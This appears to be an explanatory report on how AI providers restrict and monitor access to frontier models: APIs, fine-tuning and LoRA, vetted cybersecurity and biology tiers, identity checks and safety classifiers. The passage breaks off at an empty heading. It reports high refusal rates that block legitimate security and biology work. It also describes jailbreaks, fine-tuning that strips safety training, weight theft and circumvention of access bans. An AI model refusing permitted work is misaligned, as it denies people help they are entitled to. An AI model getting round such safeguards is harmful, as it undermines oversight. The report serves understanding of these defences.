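# Access controls on AI model APIs and the debate over fine-tuning frontier models

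## What can a provider grant or withhold through an API?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rarely give customers a copy; they keep the models on their own computers and sell access. Members of the public use a website or an app. A business that wants to build a model into its own product uses an application programming interface (API), through which its software sends requests and receives answers. Neither group gets the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run and change the model without going through the company that made it.

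Keeping the weights lets the company, usually called the provider, choose its customers, set rules for them and monitor how they use the model. The provider also chooses whether to offer fine-tuning, which changes the weights by training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning can make a model better at a narrow job, such as sorting legal documents, but it can also make it worse at refusing dangerous requests. People disagree about how much access providers should grant. Software developers and outside researchers want wide access, but the same access can help someone planning a cyberattack or a fraud. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, so a provider's restrictions can't stop people from using those models instead.

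### What happens when a customer calls a model

A request to a text API contains the customer's text, specifies a model and sets a few options, such as how much reasoning the model should do. It also includes a secret key that identifies the customer's account. The provider's servers check the key, run the text through the model's weights and send back an answer, with a count of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the customer will pay for.

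Because all of this runs on hardware the provider controls, the provider can log a request, screen it with a second model, withhold the answer or refuse to serve the account. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says the company also monitors GPT-6 Astra, one of its strongest models of 2026, for signs that the model itself is misbehaving, and that the system raises an alert when it finds them. The provider can also limit how many requests an account makes. The limits on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page range from 5,000 requests a minute in the lowest tier to 15,000 in the highest, and an account moves up as it spends more.

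A provider can still withdraw a model after a customer has built a product on it. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and its reasoning model o3 on December 11, 2026, six months after announcing the date. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but preview models may get only two weeks. It also reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. When a model shuts down, so do customers' fine-tuned versions of it. Someone who had downloaded the weights could keep running the model after the shutdown date.

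### From GPT-3 to "structured access"

OpenAI set the pattern in June 2020, when it released its language model GPT-3 through an API and kept the weights private. OpenAI (2020) explained that sales would help pay for its research, that few organisations could have run such large models anyway, and that an API made misuse easier to deal with, because the company could widen or narrow access as it learned what people did with the model. OpenAI had published the weights of the earlier GPT-2, and it acknowledged that malicious use is difficult to prevent after such a release. The company had both commercial and safety reasons to choose an API, so the choice itself gives little evidence of how much each counted.

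OpenAI's early controls were strict. It opened the API as a private beta and reviewed every application before it could go live, asking how open-ended and risky it was and who would use it. The company worried most about applications that let people generate large amounts of any text they liked. Tens of thousands of researchers applied to a separate academic programme, and OpenAI started with a very small number of them.

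*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) turned this practice into a theory. A trained model is both information, in the form of a file that people can copy and inspect, and a tool. Publishing the file gives away both, while an API lets people use the tool without getting the file. Shevlane argued that publishing a model with some piece held back works badly, and gave the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers worried about offensive output, so they released the model without the code needed to produce text. The model was useless until a user found replacement code online, and then that user had all of it. No partial release would have allowed the good uses and blocked the bad ones. Published information also spreads from one recipient to the next, and its author cannot take it back.

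Structured access, as Shevlane defines it, needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use a system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the system, or building their own copy, to escape the use controls. Training a model to avoid a dangerous subject achieves little if users can retrain it.

Shevlane considered the objection that this concentrates power in AI companies, which have a commercial interest in the outcome and answer to nobody for their decisions. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules that providers apply, and that open release spreads power less than it seems to, because each user gains the freedom to use the technology but no say over how anyone else uses it. The second point is fair, but it does not show that a company should hold the power instead. The reply therefore depends mostly on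 outside bodies setting the rules, and in 2020 OpenAI was writing its own.

A year later, Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) replaced the choice between open and closed with six positions: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open. More open releases make a system easier for outsiders to audit and study, but make its risks harder for the developer to control. A system doesn't always stay in one position. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, studying possible harms as it went. Stability AI planned a similar staged release for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, starting with a hosted version, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

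### The levels of access

Solaiman's scale covers whole systems, including training data and code. A finer scale is more useful to a customer working out what they can do with one model. Each row below gives a kind of access that the rows above it do not.

| Level | What the customer receives | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Chat product | A website or app for conversation | Use by hand, within the features on offer |
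| Text API | Answers to requests sent by software | Building products; testing the model on thousands of prompts |
| Token probabilities | The likelihood the model gave to possible next tokens | Measuring how sure the model was, and what it nearly wrote |
| Visible reasoning | The working a model writes before its answer | Checking how the model reached the answer |
| Fine-tuning API | A private version, trained on the customer's data, that stays with the provider | Lasting changes to the model's behaviour |
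| Internal activations | The numbers inside the model as it processes a request | Studying the mechanism behind an answer |
| Full weights | The model itself | Running, inspecting and changing it without the provider |

Providers can grant one level of access on this scale while withholding a lower one. For example, OpenAI let customers fine-tune its reasoning model o4-mini but kept the model's raw reasoning hidden.

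A provider can grant many capabilities through a text API while withholding others. GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input in one request and can search the web, run code and operate a computer. However, OpenAI supports three of the 18 endpoints, or types of request, listed on the model's page, and fine-tuning is not one of them.

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An API can return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, usually as logarithms ("logprobs"). A researcher can then see whether a model that answered "no" was almost certain or close to saying "yes", which the text alone does not show. OpenAI no longer returns logprobs when a GPT-6 model reasons before answering. Customers can turn reasoning off on some GPT-6 models, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so those two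 never return logprobs.

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and the large American providers all withhold the original text, partly to make their models harder to copy. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide offers customers a summary instead, though some must first verify their organisation to get it. Customers still pay for the hidden text. In a sample response in the guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning that the customer cannot read. Anthropic's *Thinking* documentation describes a similar arrangement, in which a separate model writes the summary, many models return no summary unless the customer asks for one, and no setting returns the original. The customer also receives an encrypted copy of the full reasoning and must send it back unchanged in later turns of some conversations so that the model can continue its reasoning. Google also supplies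 summaries through its Gemini API.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek, by contrast, returns the chain of thought through its API next to the answer, as its *Thinking Mode* page shows. For an earlier model, it invited customers to "view, display, and distill" the chain of thought, where distilling means training another model on the text. Anyone running OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss can also read its chain of thought, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* notes that the company's hosted models will not offer this "for the time being". A provider can therefore hide the reasoning only when it runs the model itself.

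With a fine-tuning API, the customer uploads training data, the provider runs the training, and the customer calls the resulting model like any other. Shevlane described this in 2022 as modification "at arm's length", in which the developer could vet each proposed change. OpenAI offered such a service for years and is now closing it.

Access to activations is rarer, and GPT-6 Astra has no endpoint for it. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a model's layers produce as it processes a request. Interpretability researchers use them to work out what the model is representing. Shevlane proposed two ways to allow this access without giving away the model. A provider could run an analysis program sent by a researcher and return the results, or it could open a deeper interface to approved researchers who agree not to share anything that would help others rebuild the model. Shevlane left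 open how much detail a provider could safely reveal, whether single neurons or only the broad activity of each layer.

A provider that releases a model's weights, as in the last row of the table, has nothing left to withhold. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do everything in the rows above, though the largest models need far more than a home computer. Solaiman notes that downloadable models support more robust research, but that users can more easily erode or disable their safety controls.

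### Three ways to fine-tune

OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide covers the three main methods. They differ in what the customer supplies.

In supervised fine-tuning the customer supplies prompts with a good answer to each. Training adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce those answers. For a prompt x and an example answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it tries to maximise the sum

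Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which is the log-probability that the model gives to each token of the example, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The method suits jobs where someone can write down the right output, such as classifying documents or keeping to a fixed format. A customer could put a few examples in the prompt instead, but a training set can hold far more of them than a prompt can, and later requests become shorter and cheaper.

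Preference fine-tuning is useful when people can say which of two answers is better but would struggle to write an ideal one. Each training example contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* guide covers the company's technique of that name, which trains the model directly on these pairs to favour the preferred kind of answer. Typical uses include adjusting tone and style.

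Reinforcement fine-tuning needs prompts and a grader, a program that turns any answer into a score. The model writes several answers to each prompt, the grader scores them, and training shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The cycle repeats until the data runs out or the customer stops it. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide gives the example of a model that learns to answer questions about a fictional company's security policy. It must reply "yes", "no" or "needs review" and explain why. Half of the score depends on whether the label exactly matches the right one, and the other half on a second AI model's rating of the explanation, from 0 to 1. A correct label with an explanation rated 0.5 scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

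A provider that wants to check what customers are teaching its models needs to examine different material depending on the fine-tuning method. In supervised fine-tuning, the example answers show the behaviour the customer wants. Reinforcement fine-tuning instead specifies much of that behaviour in a scoring rule, and the model learns from answers it writes during training. A provider that screened only the uploaded prompts could therefore miss the purpose of a reinforcement fine-tuning job.

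### Low-rank adaptation

Any of the three methods could adjust every weight in a model, but that is expensive and leaves the provider with a complete new model for every customer. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, give the example of GPT-3, whose 175 billion weights take up about 350 gigabytes. A hundred fine-tuned versions would fill 35 terabytes.

Their solution, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. If W is one of these, the adapted model uses

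W + BA

in its place, where B and A are two much thinner matrices that, multiplied together, give a grid the same size as W. Their shared inner dimension is the rank, r. When an input x arrives, the layer computes Wx + BAx, the original output plus a correction. B starts out as all zeros, so before any training the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. Training then changes only B and A.

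*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models (2023)* gives the number of values LoRA trains for one matrix as r × (inputs + outputs), where r is the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 values for it, about 0.4% as many.

A correction of rank 8 can only push the layer's output in eight independent directions, so the method assumes that adapting a model to a new task requires only a simple change. Hu and colleagues found that this assumption mostly held. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, a small model called RoBERTa averaged 87.2 with LoRA and 86.4 with full fine-tuning, although LoRA trained only 0.3 million numbers instead of 125 million. On GPT-3, a correction of rank one or two could be enough for matrices whose full rank was 12,288.

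LoRA appeals to providers because customized models take up little storage and are quick to switch between. With LoRA at rank 4, applied to some of GPT-3's matrices, each customer's version came to about 35 megabytes. A hundred of them, plus one shared copy of the base model, fit into roughly 354 gigabytes. A server can keep the base model in memory and load each customer's adapter matrices, B and A, as needed. Adding BA into the base weights W beforehand makes the adapted model as fast as the original, but then requests from different customers are hard to process together. Keeping BA separate lets the server pick a different adapter for each request, but is somewhat slower.

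LoRA cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Providers can use this method, and so can anyone who downloads an open-weight model, for any purpose.

### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Providers build some safeguards into the model and run others on their servers. Safety training adjusts the model's weights to teach it to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended, so this protection goes wherever the model goes. The safeguards on the provider's servers include safety classifiers (separate models that check requests or answers and can block or reroute them), monitoring of account activity over time, and checks on who the customer is.

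Shevlane described a similar choice for a developer that does not want its language model to diagnose illnesses. The developer could make the model less able to help by removing medical text from its training data, or it could vet customers and turn away those who want the model for diagnosis. Shevlane distinguished software from procedures, so a classifier packaged with a model counts as software, as does safety training. For questions about fine-tuning, it makes more sense to distinguish what is in the model's weights from what is outside them, because retraining the main model does not alter a separate classifier.

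A customer's level of access determines which safeguards they can undo. Through a text API, a customer can try to get around the safeguards with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make them fail, but cannot change them. Fine-tuning can undo safety training because both work by changing the model's weights. The classifiers and account checks stay in place, since requests to the tuned model still pass through the provider's servers. Someone who has downloaded the weights can retrain the model and run it without a classifier.

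A provider can base API controls on information that the model lacks. Safety training has to produce one set of weights for every customer, and the model's input is limited to the conversation. A provider that checks accounts can give a known security company an answer that it refuses to a stranger who sends the same words. It can also detect a pattern across hundreds of requests that look harmless individually, and it can change the rules the same day without retraining the model.

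Some models, such as those in self-driving cars, must run on the customer's own machine, so researchers have tried to build protections into the models themselves. Shevlane lists three approaches from between 2018 and 2021. One distils the model into a smaller, simpler one that is less suited to fine-tuning. Another, MimosaNet, adds weights that have no effect on performance until somebody alters them, when performance changes dramatically. The third makes the model work well only with a secret key. Shevlane still judged local protection "an uphill struggle", because users have so much control over software on their own computers.

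Safeguards outside the weights work only while the weights stay on the provider's servers. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the classifiers, logs or account checks. These safeguards also depend on someone acting on what they show. For example, developers who built narrow chatbots on GPT-3 were supposed to keep them narrow, and Shevlane wrote that OpenAI could "in theory" notice from the prompts if they did not.

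## Who is allowed to use the strongest models?

Almost anyone in a supported country can use the general models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, but in 2026 both companies restricted more of their models' help with hacking and advanced biology to vetted customers. The lightest checks cover a customer's location, ownership and spending. Stricter checks verify the customer's identity, and the strictest also cover line of work and account security.

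### Location, ownership and spending

Anthropic's terms forbid the use of its models in some countries. By September 2025, businesses in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran could not buy its services, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), and OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China.

A company can easily get around a rule about location by opening a subsidiary elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) acknowledged that companies from restricted regions were doing this, and extended the ban to organisations they control anywhere in the world. The ban includes any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. A firm in Singapore with a 60% owner in Shenzhen would lose access. A firm with a 40% owner there might keep it, but a smaller stake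 could also count, because majority ownership is only one form of control that the ban covers.

Anthropic's main reason for the restriction was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The company also worried that these customers would use its models to build competing ones. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called the restriction the first of its kind by a US AI company, and TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that it could reduce revenue by hundreds of millions of dollars. Giving up that much revenue suggests the restriction was not just for show, though keeping out future competitors also has commercial value.

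Spending is a rougher test. In 2025 OpenAI's spending tiers affected which models an account could use, as well as how many requests it could make. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, OpenAI staff explained that customers could use the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini either by verifying their organisation or by belonging to a "trust group". These groups mostly contained accounts in the two highest tiers that also met other conditions, such as account age and a good billing record. A long payment history is hard to fake quickly, but a new, honest company can't have one and a well-funded criminal can buy one.

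### Proving who the customer is

OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025 for API customers who wanted access to some of its most advanced models. By October 2026 it had two parts, and a product could require either or both. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* guide describes both parts.

For the business check, a company gives its legal name, its address and, if OpenAI asks, a tax or registration number and official documents. OpenAI may compare these with government records and screen the company for legal and other risks. For the identity check, a person photographs a physical passport, driving licence or similar card from a supported country, and may also have to take a selfie to compare with it. OpenAI rejects scans, screenshots and digital IDs. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. This rule was looser in 2025, when OpenAI staff told a developer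 on the forum that an ID could be reused after 90 days.

A customer who fails keeps whatever access they already had. OpenAI will not manually override the result or give further details about it, but some customers can retry or appeal.

These checks establish that a real person or registered company is behind an account. They reveal little about what that customer intends to do, a limitation that matters most in fields where honest and criminal users make the same requests.

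### Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security work

Cybersecurity is one of those fields. Companies pay penetration testers to try to break into their systems and find the weak points before a criminal does. Testers and criminals both need exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw, so a model that refuses every request for one blocks both. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, August 2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

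The companies give wider permissions to customers whose identity and purpose they have checked, an approach they often call "trusted access." OpenAI's programme for security work is called Daybreak. On August 10, 2026, OpenAI divided it into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue covers defensive work, such as analysing malware, responding to a break-in and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing and exploit development. OpenAI's stated rules currently differ from model to model.

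| Model | No Daybreak access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

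Blue customers can use Astra, but it refuses their requests as often as anyone else's. OpenAI says it is working on extending Astra's reduced refusals to them.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults on a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a hardware security key, a small device they need to have with them to log in. OpenAI also turns off passwords and text-message codes for these accounts, so a stolen password can't be used to log in. Existing individual members had until October 1, 2026 to comply. When OpenAI announced the two tiers in August, it described both as open to approved individuals, but it now accepts applications for Red only from businesses. A few individuals have kept their Red access as exceptions.

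An organisation fills in a form, and then Persona, an identity-checking company, asks it to prove that it is a genuine business. OpenAI then makes its own decision. Even after approval, every Daybreak setting starts switched off. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that an owner of the organisation has to turn Daybreak on for each API project, and cannot turn it on for the default project. An API key from another project won't work. Someone using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with a ChatGPT login must also turn on a setting before making a request. Red customers have to route all logins through one company system. With these controls, a company with 2,000 employees and 12 penetration testers can give the extra permissions to just the 12.

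GPT-6 Cyber has the tightest rules. OpenAI released it on November 5, 2026. According to the company's results, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model wrote working exploits for 948 known Linux vulnerabilities, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 with the same tools. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber's hacking ability as Critical on the company's own risk scale, one step above its predecessor. The model went first to a select group of Red customers, who need separate approval and normally have to send API requests from internet addresses they have registered in advance.

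Daybreak customers may not resell access, build it into a product or pass other people's requests through it. OpenAI has vetted its customers but not their clients, so one approved firm that forwarded requests could let anyone bypass the vetting. Firms that want to serve outside clients must apply to a separate partner programme.

### The same request from three customers

Suppose a hospital group learns of a flaw in the software behind its patient website. Three accounts each send an OpenAI model an identically worded request to write an exploit for the flaw and run it against the live site, to find out whether an intruder could get in.

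The first belongs to an unverified developer using GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's servers screen the request and may block it, and if it gets through, the model will almost certainly refuse. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced security requests under standard safeguards. The developer can still ask the model to review the website's code and write a patch.

The second account belongs to an independent security researcher with Daybreak Blue, who has passed the identity check and signed in with a hardware key. OpenAI doesn't apply the server-side screening to this account, but the model still refuses most requests like this one. OpenAI gives penetration testing of live systems as an example of what GPT-5.6 Sol declines even without the screening. With Blue access, the model completed 2.0% of the test requests. The researcher could get more help by asking how serious the flaw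 is or whether a patch has fixed it.

The third account belongs to a testing firm with Daybreak Red. An administrator has switched Red on for one project, and the firm sends the request from that project to GPT-5.6 Cyber. This model completed 95.0% of the test requests, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, so the firm will probably get its exploit.

Out of 1,000 requests at this level of difficulty, the three customers would get about 15, 20 and 950 answers. The Red customer gets far more than the Blue customer because Blue removes a safeguard that runs on OpenAI's servers, while Red gives access to a model that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. The test leaves out most of the everyday defensive work that Blue is for, so it understates what Blue customers gain.

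None of the three accounts proves that the hospital agreed to the test. OpenAI requires customers to have permission from the owner of any system they test, and relies on signed declarations and monitoring to enforce this.

### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos

Anthropic first gave access to a much smaller group. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and shared it only with selected organisations through an initiative called Project Glasswing. At least a few unauthorised parties got access anyway, according to thevergetoday's *Openai daybreak security ai* (2026). Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries.

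In June Anthropic switched to offering one model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced the November versions, explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos is for organisations and security researchers that Anthropic has vetted. OpenAI instead trains separate models for its most trusted security customers. Because anyone who got past Fable's safeguards would have the abilities of Mythos, Anthropic has to be confident in Fable's safety classifiers before selling it to the public.

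Security professionals apply for access through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which opened in April 2026 with one form and one level of access. Two weeks later, OpenAI adopted a similar system, restricting its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders (AppSec Santa, 2026). In October, Anthropic divided its programme into three tiers (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
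|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Testing power grids, flight systems and other critical infrastructure |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

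Applicants for the two upper tiers have to prove more than their identity. A penetration-testing firm needs an outside credential in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without one can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates and a recent report or client reference. A company's own testing team has to document its security programme and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves the tests. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually won't be enough. A criminal who could pass an identity check with a stolen passport would find this evidence much harder to fake. The US government also takes part in the review for Specialized Access.

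Anthropic rejects some applicants for reasons other than weak evidence. In October 2026, an earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page listed several, including having a main business outside defence, being located where the authorities could force a company to hand over its access, and serving mostly military, intelligence or police agencies. The location criterion applies the reasoning behind the 2025 ownership rule to companies in any country.

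Anthropic's lowest vetted tier is less restrictive than OpenAI's. An independent bug hunter on an ordinary paid plan can apply for Defense Access and use Mythos with reduced safeguards, whereas OpenAI's Daybreak Blue would leave Astra's safeguards unchanged for the same person. Anthropic also lets approved firms do security work for clients, but it must approve each service separately. In a managed service, the firm's staff run the model and the client sees only finished work. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let a firm's clients prompt the model themselves.

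Some requests remain off limits in every tier, including help with extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Members must also normally let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse.

### Vetted access for biology

Approval for security work does not carry over to biology. Anthropic's cyber programme does not change the biology safeguards, so a hospital with both a security team and a research laboratory would have to apply twice.

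Biologists waited longer for access to the strongest models. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* acknowledged that Fable still blocked professional questions about biology and drug development, and that researchers in those fields had to use the less capable Opus models. Anthropic was working with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos, and had just enrolled the first participants. The programme was still invitation-only in September, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. By November 9, organisations doing biomedical research could apply.

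OpenAI has more than one access route for life-science research. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use its general models for legitimate life-science work, and directs those that need the most capable biology tools to a separate model, GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another scheme, which offers less restricted services to selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls before deciding. It concedes that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. All of these routes are for organisations, so a biologist without an institution has fewer options than a freelance security researcher.

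Besides vetting, more precise safeguards can reduce that friction. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported in September 2026 that changes to Anthropic's safeguards would mean 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and about 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. People who had been hitting those blocks benefited without having to verify their identity. If classifiers keep getting more precise, fewer honest customers will need vetted access.

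### The pause on general release

Classifiers can also be too weak. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models for that reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. Anthropic found that its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to the essay as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The pause will last until the classifiers improve and has already delayed some launches.

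The decision follows from how Anthropic sells its models. If the public version of a new model depends on classifiers to block its most dangerous abilities, and the classifiers aren't good enough, the company can release the model only to people it trusts. A pause on general release still allows this kind of limited release, which Anthropic had used for Mythos Preview in April. The company also restricted its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

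### What identity checks achieve, and what they cost

The most practical argument for identity checks is that they make bans last. A provider that closes an anonymous account may see the same person return an hour later with a new email address. If each person can verify only one account, the banned user needs someone else's passport and face to return. Checks also let a provider that finds an attack in its logs connect it to a name and help the police. People who know they can be traced may decide not to try. Deterrence is the weakest of the three arguments, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published evidence of how many people the checks discourage, and a hacker whose government protects them has little to fear from being identified.

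Determined attackers can buy a stolen identity, pay a willing stranger to take the selfie, or take over the account of a customer who has already passed. OpenAI's hardware keys and Anthropic's short-lived API keys make takeovers harder, and Anthropic will stop allowing API keys for Defense Access altogether on December 15, 2026. These measures don't help when an approved person gives access away. Chinese-owned companies used Anthropic's models through foreign subsidiaries, and unauthorised parties reached Mythos Preview when only selected partners were supposed to have it. Both cases suggest that checks reduce the number of people who get in but do not keep out well-resourced groups, which are most able to do serious damage. Checks probably work best against amateurs and opportunists, who would otherwise be the easiest people for a powerful model to help.

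Traceability also reduces customers' privacy. They hand over an image of a government ID and often of their face, in many cases to an outside company such as Persona. If this data leaks, they can't change their face or date of birth the way they could change a password. If the provider also logs requests, anyone with access to both sets of records can connect a legal name to everything that person asked. This matters most to people with good reasons for staying anonymous, such as a security researcher investigating their own government. A provider could reduce the risk by deleting the documents after checking them and keeping only the result, but it would then find it harder to recognise a banned person who came back.

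Small firms, individuals and people in some countries have a harder time getting access. Anthropic's Red Team Access requires background checks, company-controlled devices and restrictions on outgoing network traffic. A bank already has these, but a two-person firm may struggle to afford them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI accepts applications from individuals for its offensive tiers. OpenAI's identity check works only with documents from supported countries, and both companies' security programmes require individuals to have a paid plan, which costs more relative to income in poorer countries. A hospital in a poorer country may be as exposed to attackers as one in the United States.

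Both companies have tried to ease these restrictions. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced in September 2026, commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services in the United States and abroad. Anthropic has its alternative route for small testing firms and says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible for its top tier. Subsidies don't help organisations that don't qualify because of where they are or what documents they hold.

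Some honest applicants fail without learning why. One developer in the forum thread on OpenAI's verification reported about ten failed attempts, and another had been unable to verify "for months". OpenAI staff replied that an account could fail because it had tripped an "integrity flag", even if the ID was valid and the customer was in a high spending tier. Others failed because they had already used the same ID for another organisation, or because of technical faults. One customer complained that Persona had rejected genuine documents because the person had aged in the 12 years since the photograph. OpenAI then looked into the account and found that it had since been approved. The thread shows that some rejections were mistakes and that customers had trouble getting them corrected, but it can't show how common the failures are, because people post on such threads when something has gone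 wrong.

Anthropic has been more open about its errors. In July 2026 it told applicants to its cyber programme that it expected to reject some eligible ones by mistake, and that approved users might still find legitimate work blocked. Rejected applicants can now reapply after seven days. Anthropic's safeguards team told one applicant in a September 2026 email that approved users can report wrongful blocks through a form. AppSec Santa's author was blocked one morning and approved by the afternoon.

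Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many applicants it approves, how many honest ones it rejects, or how many dishonest ones it lets in. The 95.0% that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 Cyber measures how often the model answers, not how well the company screens applicants.

Small differences in these rates would matter a lot, because attackers are probably a tiny share of applicants. If 10,000 people applied and ten of them were planning a crime, a check that caught nine of the ten but wrongly rejected 5% of everyone else would turn away about 500 honest people. If it wrongly rejected 0.5%, it would turn away about 50. These figures are invented, and outsiders can't replace them with real ones until the companies publish theirs.

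## How do providers limit and monitor what customers do?

Most customers have passed few identity checks or none, so OpenAI and Anthropic also have to control what people do once they have access. The controls include written rules, automatic filters and reviews of an account's activity over several weeks. Approved security firms get fewer refusals but are still subject to some of this monitoring. Most of the controls require the provider's systems to read what customers write, which brought Anthropic into conflict with some of its largest customers in 2026.

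### One request, layer by layer

Suppose that in June 2026 a pharmacy student asked Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released to the public, how a toxin in snake venom lowers blood pressure. The question is about a poison, but it also has an obvious medical use, because scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from venom.

The student agreed to Anthropic's usage policy when opening the account. A written policy gives the company grounds to close an account and defines for its staff what the other safeguards should catch, but it doesn't block anything by itself. At Anthropic, a single Safeguards team develops these policies, influences the model's training, tests for harmful outputs, enforces the rules in real time and looks for new kinds of misuse.

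Next, Fable's safety training might lead it to answer the question, refuse it, or explain the biology without anything a poisoner could use. A user may get help by telling a convincing false story when an honest request would have failed.

Anthropic uses safety classifiers to check every request to Fable 5, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The classifiers can block a request before Fable starts answering or stop an answer partway through. They also check everything else Fable reads, including uploaded files, web search results and its memory of earlier chats, so text the customer never typed can trigger a block. They look for offensive hacking, biology that could help either a researcher or an attacker, and attempts to copy the model. They also block a narrow set of requests about building large AI systems.

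In June, a question about a toxin would almost certainly have triggered the biology classifier. The student would have seen a notice that the model had switched, then an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Opus can answer most ordinary questions well, so a false alarm disrupts an honest user less than a refusal would, while an attacker gets only the weaker model's help. Opus also has its own safeguards and may refuse too. The chat stays on Opus until the student switches back, and the original question can then trigger another fallback because it is still part of the conversation.

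Developers who use the API have to set up the switching themselves. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), published on launch day, explains how. If they don't set it up, their software receives a technically successful response that contains a stop reason but no answer.

Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests. If the biology classifier stops a request before Fable has written anything, the customer still pays, which makes it expensive to probe the safeguards with thousands of attempts. Anthropic doesn't charge for hacking requests blocked at that stage. It says its false-alarm rates are lowest in the categories it bills for, but biologists still pay when the classifier blocks a legitimate request.

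All of this happens while the customer waits. Automated systems, and sometimes people, also carry out a slower review that looks for patterns across many requests. This review requires storing the requests, which Anthropic had agreed not to do for many business customers.

### Fable 5's safety margin

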